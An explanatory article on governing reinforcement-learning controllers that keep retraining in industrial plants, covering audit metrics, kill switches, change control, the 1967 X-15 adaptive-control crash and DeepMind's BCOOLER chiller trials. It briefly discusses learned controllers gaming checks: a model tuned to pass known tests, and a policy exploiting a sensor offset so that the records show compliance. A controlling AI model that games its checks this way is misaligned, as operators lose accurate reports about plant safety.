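# Governance contracts for reinforcement-learning controllers that keep learning in industrial plants

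## What an adaptive control agent is and what a governance contract has to cover

An industrial controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a plant and adjusts the plant's equipment to keep it in a desired condition. Most controllers follow rules that an engineer wrote and tuned by hand. In the last decade or so, engineers have also built controllers with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns its own rule by trying actions and measuring the results. Some of these controllers keep learning from plant data after installation, so the version running in June may differ from the one that passed its tests in May.

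An adaptive control agent is a reinforcement-learning controller that keeps learning while it runs in an industrial plant ("agent" is the field's word for whatever takes the actions). A governance contract is a written set of conditions, partly enforced by machine, that specify when such a controller may run, when it may change, and when people or software must stop it. It is not a commercial contract, though a buyer might attach it to one. The trade press now mostly uses "agent" for software assistants that coordinate work around the machines, for instance by routing repair jobs. TechTarget, a trade publication, distinguishes these assistants from systems that control equipment.

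### A control loop

A large building usually cools its air with chilled water. Pumps send the water round the building, where it picks up heat. A chiller (a big refrigeration machine) then removes the heat, and cooling towers release it outdoors. Suppose the water should leave the chiller at 7 °C, a target called the setpoint. If a sensor reads 8 °C, the controller compares the reading with the setpoint and makes the compressor work harder, and a moment later the sensor takes another reading. This cycle is a control loop, and engineers call it closed because each adjustment changes the next reading.

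Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the general form in three lines:

- xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ): the plant's next condition depends on its present condition x, the control action u and outside disturbances w.
- yₖ = h(xₖ, vₖ): the sensors report that condition with some noise v.
- uₖ = πₖ(yₖ, rₖ): the controller turns the readings y and the setpoint r into an action.

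The function π is the policy. The small k counts time steps, and writing it on π allows the policy itself to change from one step to the next.

Reinforcement learning finds π without first writing down f. The worked numbers from here on are for an example plant with the dimensions that *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) gives for chiller plants whose controller was retrained every day. Every five minutes the controller receives the state, which is 50 measurements such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines are on. It returns the action, which is 12 values, some of them setpoints and some on/off commands. The reward is a single number that scores the result, here the negative of the energy used in those five minutes. The learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, Σ γᵗrₜ, where the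 discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The policy is usually a neural network, or a search that uses a network to score many candidate actions and picks one.

Exploration means deliberately taking an action that does not currently look best. Learning requires it because data contain only the consequences of actions that someone has taken. A bad trial does no harm in a simulated game, but on the example plant it happens on a real chiller with people in the building.

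Reinforcement learning also does not keep a plant within its limits by default. The usual remedy is to bound violations, but Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* that the standard version bounds only the expected total over many runs, so any single run may still break a limit. Process plants typically need every step to stay within limits, both during and after training. For model-free reinforcement learning, which uses no model of the plant's physics, Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees about the closed loop as "none intrinsic", so any guarantee comes from something built around the policy.

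### Three things that people call adaptive

A frozen policy responds to conditions without changing. The example plant's policy outputs different setpoints on a hot afternoon than on a cool morning because the measurements differ, but the rule that maps measurements to setpoints stays as the engineers installed it, so πₖ = π at every step. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), who argue in *Position* that deployed reinforcement learning should never stop learning, call the practice of deploying a frozen policy train-then-fix. Their examples include the Go program AlphaGo and the learned controllers that have steered stratospheric balloons and fusion reactors.

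With periodic retraining, engineers fit a new policy to new data, install it and keep it fixed until the next one replaces it. The interval can be a year or a day. Bloor and colleagues describe a controller for acidity in open algae tanks. Its developers first trained it on recordings of a conventional controller, then fine-tuned it daily on the real process.

A controller that learns at every step has no interval between updates. Each new measurement slightly adjusts the policy's parameters, and the adjustments never shrink to zero, so the policy never settles. Classical adaptive control, a long-established relative of this approach, also adjusts a controller's parameters while it runs. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* that adaptive control traditionally requires a known model structure. Variants that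 do without a model keep no memory of earlier conditions.

| | What changes after installation | Versions in 30 days on the example plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen policy | only the outputs | 1 |
| Daily retraining | the policy, once a day | 30 |
| Learning at every step | the policy, after every decision | 8,640 |

Online adaptation is any change to the policy after installation that uses data from the plant it controls. It includes both daily retraining and learning at every step. The two can also run together. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) distinguishes learning within a deployment from learning between deployments and notes that they may overlap in time.

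Some controllers are hard to classify as frozen or adaptive. Bloor and colleagues describe a network trained on many simulated processes so that it could tune simple feedback controllers on plants outside its training. Its weights stay fixed in service, but it carries a memory of recent measurements and keeps adjusting the settings of the controller beneath it. For approval purposes the network is a frozen policy, because it runs the same rule that was tested. But the lower controller ends up with settings that nobody approved. A contract has to state whether it fixes the network's weights or the lower controller's settings.

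Behdin and colleagues argue against freezing a controller's policy because conditions change after deployment. Equipment ages, seasons change, operators' goals shift, situations arise that training never covered, and the controller's own actions alter what it meets next. A frozen policy then degrades until somebody retrains it, which they regard as a safety risk of its own. The argument is sound for plants, where wear is certain. However, their evidence that continual learning works in production comes from a code-completion tool and from ride matching at Lyft, where a poor action leads to an ignored suggestion or a slow pickup. Coursey and colleagues tested learning methods on simulated robots and found that existing ones generally failed to stay within safety limits and retain earlier skills at the same time. Some of their tests were harsh, removing a whole leg from the robot, but the learner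 was told of every change. A controller in a plant would get no such notice when a heat exchanger began to foul.

### The layers of a plant

A learned controller never runs a plant alone. The lowest layer of the plant consists of sensors and actuators, such as thermometers, valves, pumps and compressors. PID loops form the layer directly above. A PID loop is a simple feedback controller whose output u is the sum of three terms, proportional to the present error e, the error accumulated so far, and the error's rate of change: u = Kₚe + Kᵢ∫e dt + K_d de/dt. Engineers trust PID loops partly because three tuning numbers, Kₚ, Kᵢ and K_d, define the whole controller.

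Some plants have model predictive control one level above the PID loops. It uses a model of the process to predict the next minutes or hours, computes the best sequence of moves within the limits, applies the first move and then starts again. According to *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024), it usually sends setpoints to the PID loops and sits below a layer that optimises the plant's economics. Most chiller plants use hand-written rules at this level instead.

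Operators watch all this from a control room and can change a setpoint or take over a loop by hand. Alarms alert them when a measurement has left its normal range and needs a response. An interlock is hard-wired or separately programmed logic that automatically blocks an unsafe action, regardless of the controller's output. A typical one stops a chiller from starting when no water is flowing through it. The safety system brings the plant to a safe state when everything else has failed. Engineers give it its own sensors, logic and shut-off devices, and design it to formal standards, so that a fault in the control system cannot also disable the protection.

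The learned controller usually sits at the setpoint level, replacing model predictive control or hand-written rules, while the PID loops beneath it continue to hold each variable steady. Bloor and colleagues recommend this arrangement for well-understood processes. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) takes a similarly cautious approach at the PID level, using reinforcement learning to tune the controllers while keeping the existing base layer. Luo and colleagues also placed their learned controller at the setpoint level, and the building's management system checked each action for safety and could change it before it reached the equipment.

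These layers limit the damage a bad policy can do and are the main reason anyone can consider online adaptation on a live plant. They do little about slower harm, such as wasted energy, worn compressors or product slightly out of specification, because these can occur without a trip. Minimising energy use also tends to push a plant toward its limits, so an interlock may have to act more often than its designers assumed.

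### Why approval assumes a fixed controller

Regulators and companies' own safety departments approve controllers in the same way. Someone tests the controller across its operating envelope (the ranges of measurements, actions and conditions in which it may work) and records the results, and the approval applies to the version tested. Tests run in May are still good evidence in November because the controller has not changed.

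The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which is static in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A manufacturer may update learned AI as often as it likes, provided that each version goes through assurance. For learning AI "it is not possible to qualify each version", so the assurance has to address the learning itself. The FAA regards that as an open research topic that may need new rules, such as recurrent certification. The same reasoning applies to controllers that keep learning in industrial plants.

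Off-policy evaluation could test each day's new policy on the previous day's records, but it works poorly when controllers are deterministic. It multiplies each recorded result by π(u|x)/b(u|x), the probability that the new policy would have taken the recorded action divided by the probability that the old controller b took it, and it multiplies these ratios together over the whole run. Most industrial controllers are deterministic, as Bloor and colleagues observe, so the ratio is zero wherever the new policy would have acted differently. If the policies disagree on even one of the example plant's 288 daily decisions, the product is zero and that day's records provide no evidence about the new policy. Exploration reduces the problem by recording a wider range of actions, but the plant has to take those actions.

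The control loop also biases the data. Suppose the old controller ran the pumps hard on humid days and no sensor records humidity. The records then link hard pumping to poor cooling, and a network trained on them may wrongly learn that hard pumping causes poor cooling. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) analyses this bias and finds that networks perform worse in physical closed-loop use than in offline validation. The paper covers networks trained on recorded examples, without reinforcement learning, but a policy that retrains on its own plant's records is exposed to the same bias.

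### The contract and its four parts

No law or established technical standard appears to use the term "governance contract". Writing about software agents uses it in other senses. In *Contractual Skills* (2026), it means a structured file that sets out an office task's permissions, constraints and acceptance tests. ACGP's *Runtime Governance Contracts*, a preview extension to a protocol whose publishers call it a standard, uses it for a risk level and a time budget attached to each action. The ideas nearest to plant control have other names. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) assigns a separate software layer to monitor a physical agent, interrupt it, roll it back and log what happened. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, uses an illustrative example to show that rules, refusals and log entries for AI agents in buildings can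 be machine-readable.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) allows an agent's operating limits to be kept in a separately versioned operating envelope when they change faster than its behaviour. The same separation suits an adaptive plant, although there the policy may change daily while the limits should hardly change. The reason in both cases is that a new policy must not be able to introduce new limits.

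Documentation describes the approved measurements, actions, reward, operating envelope and fallback controller (the conventional controller that takes over when the learned one stops), and names the people responsible. For an adaptive controller, it must also describe the learning rule, because a description of the policy alone goes out of date at the first update. The description of the rule must include which data it uses, how often it updates the policy and how much the controller explores.

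For every control decision, the action log records the measurements the controller received, the version that produced the action, the action it requested and the action the equipment received. Requested and applied actions need separate entries because something between the policy and the machine may change the command, as at the plants Luo and colleagues worked on. Traceability also matters legally. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced cannot currently meet the essential requirements of the EU's AI Act.

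An audit metric is a quantity that software computes continuously from plant data or the action log, and a trip threshold is the value at which control passes automatically from the learned policy to the fallback controller. On the example plant, a trip might occur when chilled water stays more than 2 °C above its setpoint for three decisions in a row (fifteen minutes). The kill switch is the mechanism that takes control away from the policy, either automatically or through a button in the control room. A trip removes the policy from control, whereas an interlock blocks one action and leaves the policy running. The fallback controller must still be able to recover the plant from its condition at the moment of takeover, so the threshold has to be based on the plant's dynamics as well as the policy's past behaviour.

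The change-control plan, agreed in advance, lists which changes may go ahead without new approval, the test each must pass, and which changes require re-certification (a fresh assessment and approval). For the example plant, it might allow the daily refit on new data if the inputs, reward and limits stay the same and the new version passes a fixed set of checks before it takes control. Adding a thirteenth action or widening a temperature limit would require re-certification. Gradual change is harder to cover because thirty small permitted refits can add up to a policy that nobody would have approved in a single step, so the plan needs to limit both each change and the total change since the last approval.

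## The X-15 crash of 1967 and the failures of early adaptive controllers

Engineers used self-adjusting controllers long before reinforcement learning, and one contributed to a pilot's death. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. Its highest flight passed 350,000 feet. Two of the three X-15s had stability systems with fixed settings. The third, X-15-3, had the MH-96, a Honeywell autopilot that changed its own settings in flight. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the loss of X-15-3 on 15 November 1967 as the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

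### How the MH-96 set its own gain

The MH-96 adjusted its own gain, the number of degrees a control surface moves for each degree per second of unwanted rotation. The right gain depends on speed and altitude. At low altitude and high speed, a small movement of the tail swings the aircraft hard, while near the top of a climb even a large movement does almost nothing. Designers usually take the gain from a table based on air data, but the MH-96 had no table. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it raised the gain until the control loop began to oscillate on the verge of instability, and tried to hold it at that value, which NASA called the critical gain.

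A filter picked out the part of the control signal near the frequency at which the loop would start to oscillate. A circuit measured the size of that oscillation and compared it with a fixed reference, and small motors lowered the gain if the oscillation was too large and raised it if it was too small. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the comparison as y = |G_f(s)δ_ad| − k_set, where δ_ad is the controller's output, G_f the filter and k_set the tolerated oscillation.

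The system therefore inferred how effective the tail was from one small oscillation instead of measuring it, and other signals could distort the inference in either direction. Thompson and Welsh explain in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements all put energy into the filtered band, which drove the gain too low. A large, slow signal saturated the electronics and hid the oscillation, so the gain rose past the critical value and the loop became unstable. The oscillation then grew until the actuators were moving as fast as they could, and it became a self-sustaining oscillation called a limit cycle.

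This had happened on two flights before the crash, when the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because the pitch axis was using all the available control. The tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and a rather modest pitch command from the pilot had started one of the episodes.

NASA found that for most of its flying the system failed to stay near the critical gain, but that pilots usually could not feel the difference. The adaptation also hid broken parts. If one of the two channels on an axis failed, the other raised its gain to compensate. Over 65 flights, the pilots detected one of the two persistent failures, and maintenance technicians found eight other component failures that nobody had noticed in the air.

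### The last flight

Major Michael Adams was making his seventh X-15 flight, with a planned altitude of 250,000 feet. According to Barshi, Statler and Orr in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the B-52 released him at 10:30:07, and one minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in a wing-tip pod began to arc. The electrical noise lasted until 10:33:53. Management had not required environmental testing of the experiment before installation because the experiment did not count as flight-critical equipment.

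The noise reached the gain changer and repeatedly pushed the gains down. In thick air this would have mattered little, since the aircraft still handled acceptably at minimum gain. But the MH-96 also used the average gain to switch the reaction controls on and off. These are small rockets that steer the aircraft where there is no air for the tail to work on. They came on when the gain passed 90 per cent and went off when it fell below 60 per cent, so the noise kept them off for nearly all of the flight above the atmosphere. Thompson and Welsh note that, by bad luck, the rockets had just come back on each time Adams was due to perform a manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded when he tested it.

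A planned rocking of the wings went too far, and the nose began to drift to the right. It was 15 degrees off heading when the aircraft peaked at 266,000 feet. At 10:33:05 Adams switched to a separate manual stick for the rockets. He apparently misread his attitude display, which had two modes, and turned the nose further off heading. The aircraft was at right angles to its flight path as it fell through 240,000 feet, and then it spun. Ground control, which had no heading display, told him he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported the spin.

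Adams came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, upside down in a steep dive. According to NASA's short biography *Michael J. Adams*, he still had a good chance of rolling upright and landing. But the spin's large rotation rates and his own large commands had masked the oscillation that the gain changer relied on, and all the gains had risen to their maximum. As the air quickly thickened in the dive, the critical gain fell while the actual gain stayed at its maximum. At 10:34:37 the pitch loop entered a limit cycle. The tail surfaces swung through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second, leaving no capacity for roll control or damping. Seventeen seconds later the aircraft began to break up.

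### What the pilot could see, and what could have stopped the loop

Adams saw and reported warning lights for his flight-data computer and instruments. He had no indication that the rockets had switched off or that, about ten seconds into the spin, a protective circuit had disconnected the yaw damping. The circuit was meant to catch a failed gyroscope, and it tripped whenever the yaw rate passed 20 degrees per second. The gyroscope was working, and the aircraft really was turning that fast. A trip threshold can misfire in the same way if it cannot distinguish a broken sensor from a true emergency.

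Adams could have taken back control by overriding the automatic switching of the rockets, reducing the gain by hand or disengaging the MH-96. According to Barshi and colleagues, procedure called for disengaging it when switching to the manual stick. They think that Adams forgot, and that disengaging it would probably have prevented the limit cycle. Thompson and Welsh attribute his failure to reduce the gain during the dive to the lack of any indication of a system problem, the violent motion or the g forces. A kill switch that relies on a person was unlikely to work in those seventeen seconds.

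The MH-96's interlocks against excessive gain covered the failure of a gain-changer circuit. Here the circuit worked as designed, but its input signal no longer meant what the designers had assumed. Fixed-gain channels running in parallel set a minimum gain. The maximum was a single value for the whole flight, far above the critical gain in dense air. An automatic return to the minimum at the onset of a sustained oscillation would have used hardware already on board. Switching off all stability augmentation was a much riskier fallback, since NASA rated the chance of a successful re-entry without it as low.

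Investigators have emphasised different causes. The accident board blamed distraction, misread instruments and possible vertigo for the loss of heading, and the MH-96 for the break-up. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. They put more weight on the untested experiment and on ground control, which did not abort the flight despite clear signs of malfunction. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, also cite oversights in the design of the interface between pilot and machine.

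Dydek and colleagues used a simulation to support a simpler explanation. They assumed that the electrical fault removed 80 per cent of the effectiveness of the right tail surface, and their simulated aircraft then drifted in heading, spun and entered a limit cycle. Their further conclusion, that a modern adaptive controller would have brought every X-15 flight home safely, is much too strong. The flight record that Thompson and Welsh published shows noise lowering the gains and disabling the rockets, and they describe no such loss on one side of the tail. The simulation also failed to reproduce the excessive wing rocking or the recovery from the spin. It usefully shows that the MH-96 could fail after a sudden loss of control effectiveness, but it is weak evidence about the accident.

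### Parameter drift

Between the crash and the early 1980s, theorists proved that several adaptive schemes were stable, provided that the plant had the structure the designer assumed. Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein then tested what happened when the plant differed slightly from that structure. In their 1985 paper, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, the controller treated the plant as a single lag with a time constant of one second. The plant also had a small extra lag, of the sort every actuator has, with a time constant of roughly a fifteenth of a second.

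The controller had to find a feedback gain, ideally 1, and a setpoint gain, ideally 1.5. With the extra lag, the loop becomes unstable once the feedback gain passes about 17, well above its ideal value. With a constant setpoint, every pair in which the setpoint gain is 0.5 higher than the feedback gain gives exactly the same steady output. Steady data therefore do not distinguish gains of 1 and 1.5 from gains of 17 and 17.5.

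Rohrs and colleagues added a small oscillation to the measured output. The adaptation rule changed the feedback gain in proportion to the error multiplied by the output. Both contained the oscillation, so their product contained its square, which is never negative. The feedback gain therefore crept upward for as long as the oscillation lasted. Tracking looked fine until the gain reached the stability limit and the loop went unstable. This slow movement along a line of parameter settings that track equally well is called parameter drift.

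Drift can also cause a milder failure than a crash, called bursting, which Brian Anderson analysed in 1985. The gains drift during a quiet period until the loop starts to oscillate. The oscillation gives the estimator enough information to correct its estimates, the plant settles down, and the drift starts again. An operator sees long calm stretches with an occasional unexplained upset that ends without intervention.

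Both cases lacked persistent excitation, meaning input that keeps varying enough to determine every parameter. If φ is the vector of signals that multiply the unknown parameters, the condition requires all eigenvalues of the integral of φφᵀ to stay above a fixed positive bound over every time window of some fixed length. In a linear plant, a constant input can identify one parameter and a single sine wave can identify two.

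Even a very simple estimator can drift. Suppose it has one unknown, θ, and its error is e = (θ − θ̂)x + d, where θ̂ is the estimate, x the input and d a constant sensor bias. Let x = 0.1 and d = 0.05, and let θ̂ start at the true value. The initial error of 0.05 comes entirely from the bias, but the estimator adjusts θ̂ as if the estimate were wrong. The adjustment stops when (θ − θ̂) × 0.1 = −0.05, at θ̂ = θ + 0.5, where the error is zero.

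The usual rule adds γxe to the estimate at each update. With a learning rate γ of 1, the estimate covers 95 per cent of that distance in about 300 updates, or 25 hours at the example plant's rate of one update every five minutes. The error falls smoothly from 0.05 towards zero, so its chart looks like successful learning while the estimate gets steadily worse.

Then x rises to 1, say on the first hot day. The error becomes −0.5 + 0.05 = −0.45, nine times the size of the bias. An estimator that had never adapted would have an error of 0.05. The new data correct the estimate almost at once, but the controller has already acted on the wrong value. An audit metric therefore has to include something the learner does not train on, such as a second thermometer or an energy balance across the chiller. Biased sensors are common in plants, and Luo and colleagues encountered drifting sensors in their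 chiller trials.

### The remedies, and whether they suit neural networks

A dead zone makes the estimator ignore errors smaller than the known disturbance. Bounds keep each parameter inside a range that engineers consider physically possible. Pausing stops adaptation while the input is too weak to provide useful information about the parameters. The example could use a dead zone of 0.06, an upper bound that happens to lie 0.2 above the true value, or a pause whenever x is below 0.5.

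| Remedy | θ̂ before x rises | Error at x = 0.1 | Error when x reaches 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | θ + 0.5 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Dead zone | θ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Bound | θ + 0.2 | 0.03 | −0.15 |
| Pause | θ | 0.05 | 0.05 |

All three leave a visible error at x = 0.1, which is better than the zero error in the top row, but each has a drawback. The dead zone also stops the controller from correcting estimates that are already wrong. At x = 0.1, it would leave θ̂ unchanged even if θ̂ were 1.1 too high. A bound limits the damage from drift but does not prevent it, although it is easy to set an alarm for when a parameter reaches its bound. A paused controller cannot adapt to real wear.

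Pausing adaptation is the easiest remedy to apply to neural-network policies, because it requires no knowledge of the controller's internals. The example plant could skip its daily refit whenever the 12 actions had barely changed. The full excitation condition is harder to meet, because a day supplies 288 decisions and a network with many thousands of weights will always have combinations of weights that those data do not determine. Replay, which Coursey and colleagues describe as mixing historical data into each update, helps by keeping last summer's hot days in the training set during a mild spring.

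A learning controller explores deliberately to get varied data, but work by Rohrs and colleagues suggests that this can destabilize it. The controller they studied also became unstable when its setpoint oscillated strongly at the frequency where the neglected lag reversed the plant's response. Varied data help only if the variation is slow enough for the plant to respond as the learner assumes.

Dead zones, which stop adaptation when the error is small, carry over only partly to reinforcement learning. The designer of a classical adaptive controller can set the dead zone's width from a sensor's specification. A reinforcement learner usually computes its error by comparing its prediction with the reward received plus its own next prediction, so part of the error comes from the network itself, and no data sheet gives the size of that part. A workable substitute is to install a new version of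 the controller only when it outperforms the old one by more than the normal day-to-day variation in performance.

Bounds on parameters hardly transfer to neural networks. In the example, θ might be the cooling delivered per unit of pump speed, and an engineer can give a plausible range for it. A single network weight has no such meaning, and an engineer can infer little about the network's actions from limits on its weights. It makes more sense to bound the actions, for instance by capping how far a new version's setpoints may lie from those of the last approved version on a fixed library of plant conditions. The nearest equivalent inside the network is elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered earlier. Coursey and colleagues found that such methods only partly eased the conflict between staying safe and remembering earlier learning, even with safety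 limits that applied only on average.

Dydek and colleagues later designed an adaptive controller that directly addresses the X-15's problem. It uses the known limits of its actuators to calculate how much of the error comes from hitting them, and adapts only to the rest. A learned policy can do something similar by training on the applied actions in its action log instead of the requested ones. However, the controller's stability proof does not extend to the learned policy, because the proof requires a known plant structure and adjustable parameters that enter linearly.

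## A chiller plant whose controller was retrained every day

The best-documented case of online adaptation on real equipment is a pair of trials that Luo and colleagues ran for DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane. Their controller had millions of adjustable weights, whereas the adaptive controllers of the 1960s and 1980s adjusted only a handful of gains. The team refitted the weights every day to data from the plant being controlled. One trial was at a chiller plant that cools several buildings on a university campus, and the other was at a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

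Both plants already had fixed rules, called a sequence of operations, for when to start each machine and which setpoints to give it. The team altered the building management system so that an operator could switch between these rules and the recommendations of the learned controller, BCOOLER. The rules were therefore both the baseline for the trials and the fallback controller.

### How BCOOLER chose an action

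BCOOLER's policy is a search over candidate actions, and it has to finish each search within a minute.

The 12 actions include each chiller's temperature setpoint, which can be 40 to 52 °F (4 to 11 °C), and the number of cooling towers running. Even with only four values for each continuous setting, there are about 10 million combinations. The team, Trane and the facility managers had agreed on 59 action constraints, such as a maximum setpoint for one chiller. The program applies these constraints as it lists the combinations, which leaves about 100,000 candidates. Most of these are close to the current settings.

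Ten neural networks then score every candidate. Each takes the 50 measurements and the 12 actions and predicts 25 numbers. One is the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. Each of the other 24 is the highest or lowest value that a constrained measurement will reach in that time. The networks share a design but start from different random weights and receive the data in different orders, so they tend to disagree most where data are scarce.

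Let μ be the average of the ten predictions and σ their standard deviation. A candidate stays on the list only if μ + ασ ≤ u for every upper limit u and μ − ασ ≥ l for every lower limit l, with α set to 1. Suppose the supply water must not exceed 45 °F. A candidate with μ = 44.2 and σ = 0.5 stays because μ + ασ is 44.7. One with μ = 44.6 and σ = 0.6 is removed because μ + ασ is 45.2, even though the average prediction is within the limit.

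In 95 per cent of decisions BCOOLER exploits, picking the candidate with the lowest μ + σ for energy. In the other 5 per cent it explores. It ranks candidates by μ − σ, which favours uncertain ones, and draws one at random with better odds for the better-ranked. Suppose action A has a predicted power of 300 kW with a σ of 5, and action B 305 kW with a σ of 20. When exploiting, BCOOLER compares 305 with 325 and picks A. When exploring, it compares 295 with 285 and is more likely to pick B. If it does, the plant's meters record how much power B actually uses. At one decision every five minutes, this comes to about 14 exploratory actions a day, all from candidates that have already passed the constraints.

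One standard deviation is a small margin. Even if prediction errors followed a normal distribution and the networks' disagreement measured their spread correctly, a candidate exactly at the margin would break its limit about one time in six. The disagreement may also understate the error, because ten networks that learn from the same faulty sensor can all make the same mistake.

Software can guarantee the 59 constraints on actions, since checking them is arithmetic on the action itself. The 24 constraints on measurements depend on forecasts from networks that changed every day, so retraining could weaken this protection even if nobody changed a limit. A governance contract should list the two groups separately and back each limit that relies on a forecast with a trip threshold on the measurement itself, computed outside the learner.

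The team used hand-written rules instead of the networks to set the number of running chillers. Chillers must not start and stop more than once every two hours, so switching one off safely requires a two-hour forecast, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

### The daily refit and the tests on the model

The team retrained the networks every day on the data collected up to then. The data grew by about 10,000 examples a month, while the ten networks together have over 8 million weights, going by the published layer sizes.

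Early versions had a fault that ordinary accuracy checks missed. The old rules were deterministic and many of their actions hardly ever varied, so a network could predict energy use well from weather and load alone. When the team changed the action in the input, the prediction often stayed the same. A search that ranks actions by such predictions has little basis for choosing among them.

To detect the fault, the team wrote what it called unit tests, a term from software engineering for small automatic checks of a single behaviour. With the help of cooling engineers and past records, it drew up a few dozen relationships that any sound model should reproduce. For example, two chillers use more energy than one when the building needs about 200 tons of cooling (700 kW), but less when it needs 800 tons. Each test takes a recorded state, changes one action, holds everything else fixed and compares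 the predicted change with the expected one. The tests multiplied until nobody could review them by eye, so the team averaged them into one score:

score = average over relationships of [ average over data points of |predicted change − expected change| / norm ]

The norm puts the relationships on a common scale. The team came to rely mainly on this score when deciding whether to deploy a new model, and accepted that ordinary prediction error sometimes got worse as the score improved.

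For a change-control plan, the most useful part of the trials is the fixed test set with a single score, because it can be written into a contract before the first update. Luo and colleagues used the score to compare models with each other. They give no pass mark and do not specify whether every daily refit had to pass or only redesigned models. A contract for a plant that retrains daily has to settle both. It also needs to prevent the learner from accessing the tests, since a model tuned to pass a few dozen known checks may still be wrong elsewhere.

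The tests also led the team to change the training data. Some learned relationships, such as the effect of the number of condenser water pumps on energy use, stayed wrong until the team discarded the old controller's records, which were about ten times as numerous, and trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation. A contract that said "retrained daily on all data" would have covered the retraining before this decision but not after it, so the plan has to specify which data are used.

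### What the trials measured

The team alternated BCOOLER and the old rules by day so that both had similar weather and a similar mix of weekdays. It excluded the first two hours after each handover because the previous controller was still affecting the plant. It then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, compared the two controllers within each group, and weighted the differences by the time spent in each group. Each trial lasted three months, in a season between cool and warm weather, so BCOOLER controlled each site for roughly 45 days.

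BCOOLER saved about 9 per cent of the chiller plant's energy at one site and 13 per cent at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the smaller figure to the campus. The team had tuned the old rules before the trials, so the savings against an ordinary plant would probably be larger. Savings were greatest in cool weather and at low load, when the machines had capacity to spare. At the site for which Luo and colleagues publish the comparison, BCOOLER kept to the constraints on measurements most of the time, about as often as the old rules did.

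The design was careful and the results are good, but the controller was refit every day, so the 45 days of control at a site involved about 45 versions, none of which ran long enough to be measured on its own. The trials are therefore evidence for a learning procedure closely supervised by its developers. The FAA also wants assurance to address the learning.

The savings also grew during the trial. Luo and colleagues offer three possible reasons, but could not separate their effects: more data, software fixes and autumn weather. They also could not run ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time to measure its contribution, because each would have required running two versions side by side for longer than the trial allowed. As a result, nobody knows which of the team's precautions mattered, so a cautious contract would require approval before any of them is removed.

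The fallback controller, which used the plant's old rules, ran every second day, so operators knew that it worked and always had a recent baseline. Few owners would permanently give up half the savings for this, but a plant that ran the fallback one day in seven would lose only a seventh.

### Limits that managers had never written down

Facility managers can look at a plant and tell whether something is wrong. For the trials, they had to list in advance, as inequalities, everything that could be wrong, which they had never had to do before. Some of the resulting constraints were intricate. One used a temperature limit that moved between two values as another measurement changed, added a 3-degree allowance and capped the total. Several of its numbers were settings that a manager might change later.

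The team had first considered soft constraints, which penalize each violation so that the learner can trade comfort against energy, but nobody could say what the penalties should be. Hard limits on future measurements were impossible to guarantee, so the team settled for limits on predicted measurements, with a margin, and corrected them by hand.

Luo and colleagues repeatedly worked with Trane to fix or relax BCOOLER's constraints. Sometimes constraints that looked sensible individually conflicted in combination and left BCOOLER with no allowed action. At other times, the team compared the two controllers' decisions and found that the old rule-based controller had taken an action that BCOOLER's constraints forbade, although nobody at the plant had objected to it.

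Both methods reveal limits that are too tight but not limits that nobody thought of, because the old rules never took the plant near those limits and the records contain no example. A learner that explores is more likely than the old controller to run into one of these missing limits. The BMS's own safety checks did not depend on BCOOLER's list, so they mattered more than the length of that list might suggest.

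Under a strict contract, relaxing a constraint requires re-certification because it widens the operating envelope. The trials show that this rule would be impractical in a new plant's first months. A workable contract would set a commissioning period in which named people from the owner and the supplier may jointly change limits, recording the reason each time, and would freeze the list of limits when that period ends.

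### Sensors and software that changed during the trials

Each chiller controls its water temperature using a sensor at its own outlet, but the building's temperature limit is checked with another sensor in the common supply pipe. At one point the chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the one in the pipe, so a setpoint of 45 °F produced water that the pipe sensor measured at 43 °F, colder than the 45 °F limit required. BCOOLER learned to raise the setpoint to 47 °F, which brought the pipe reading to exactly 45 °F and saved energy.

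Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which is right if the pipe sensor was accurate. If it read 2 °F low, the water was really at 47 °F and the records wrongly showed a compliant plant. Recalibration brings a further risk. Once a technician corrects the chiller's sensor, a setpoint of 47 °F gives water at 47 °F, two degrees over the limit. After 45 days of data, one new day makes up about 2 per cent of the training set, so a refit on all the data may be slow to unlearn the old offset. The team's plots show a large jump where somebody calibrated the chiller sensors.

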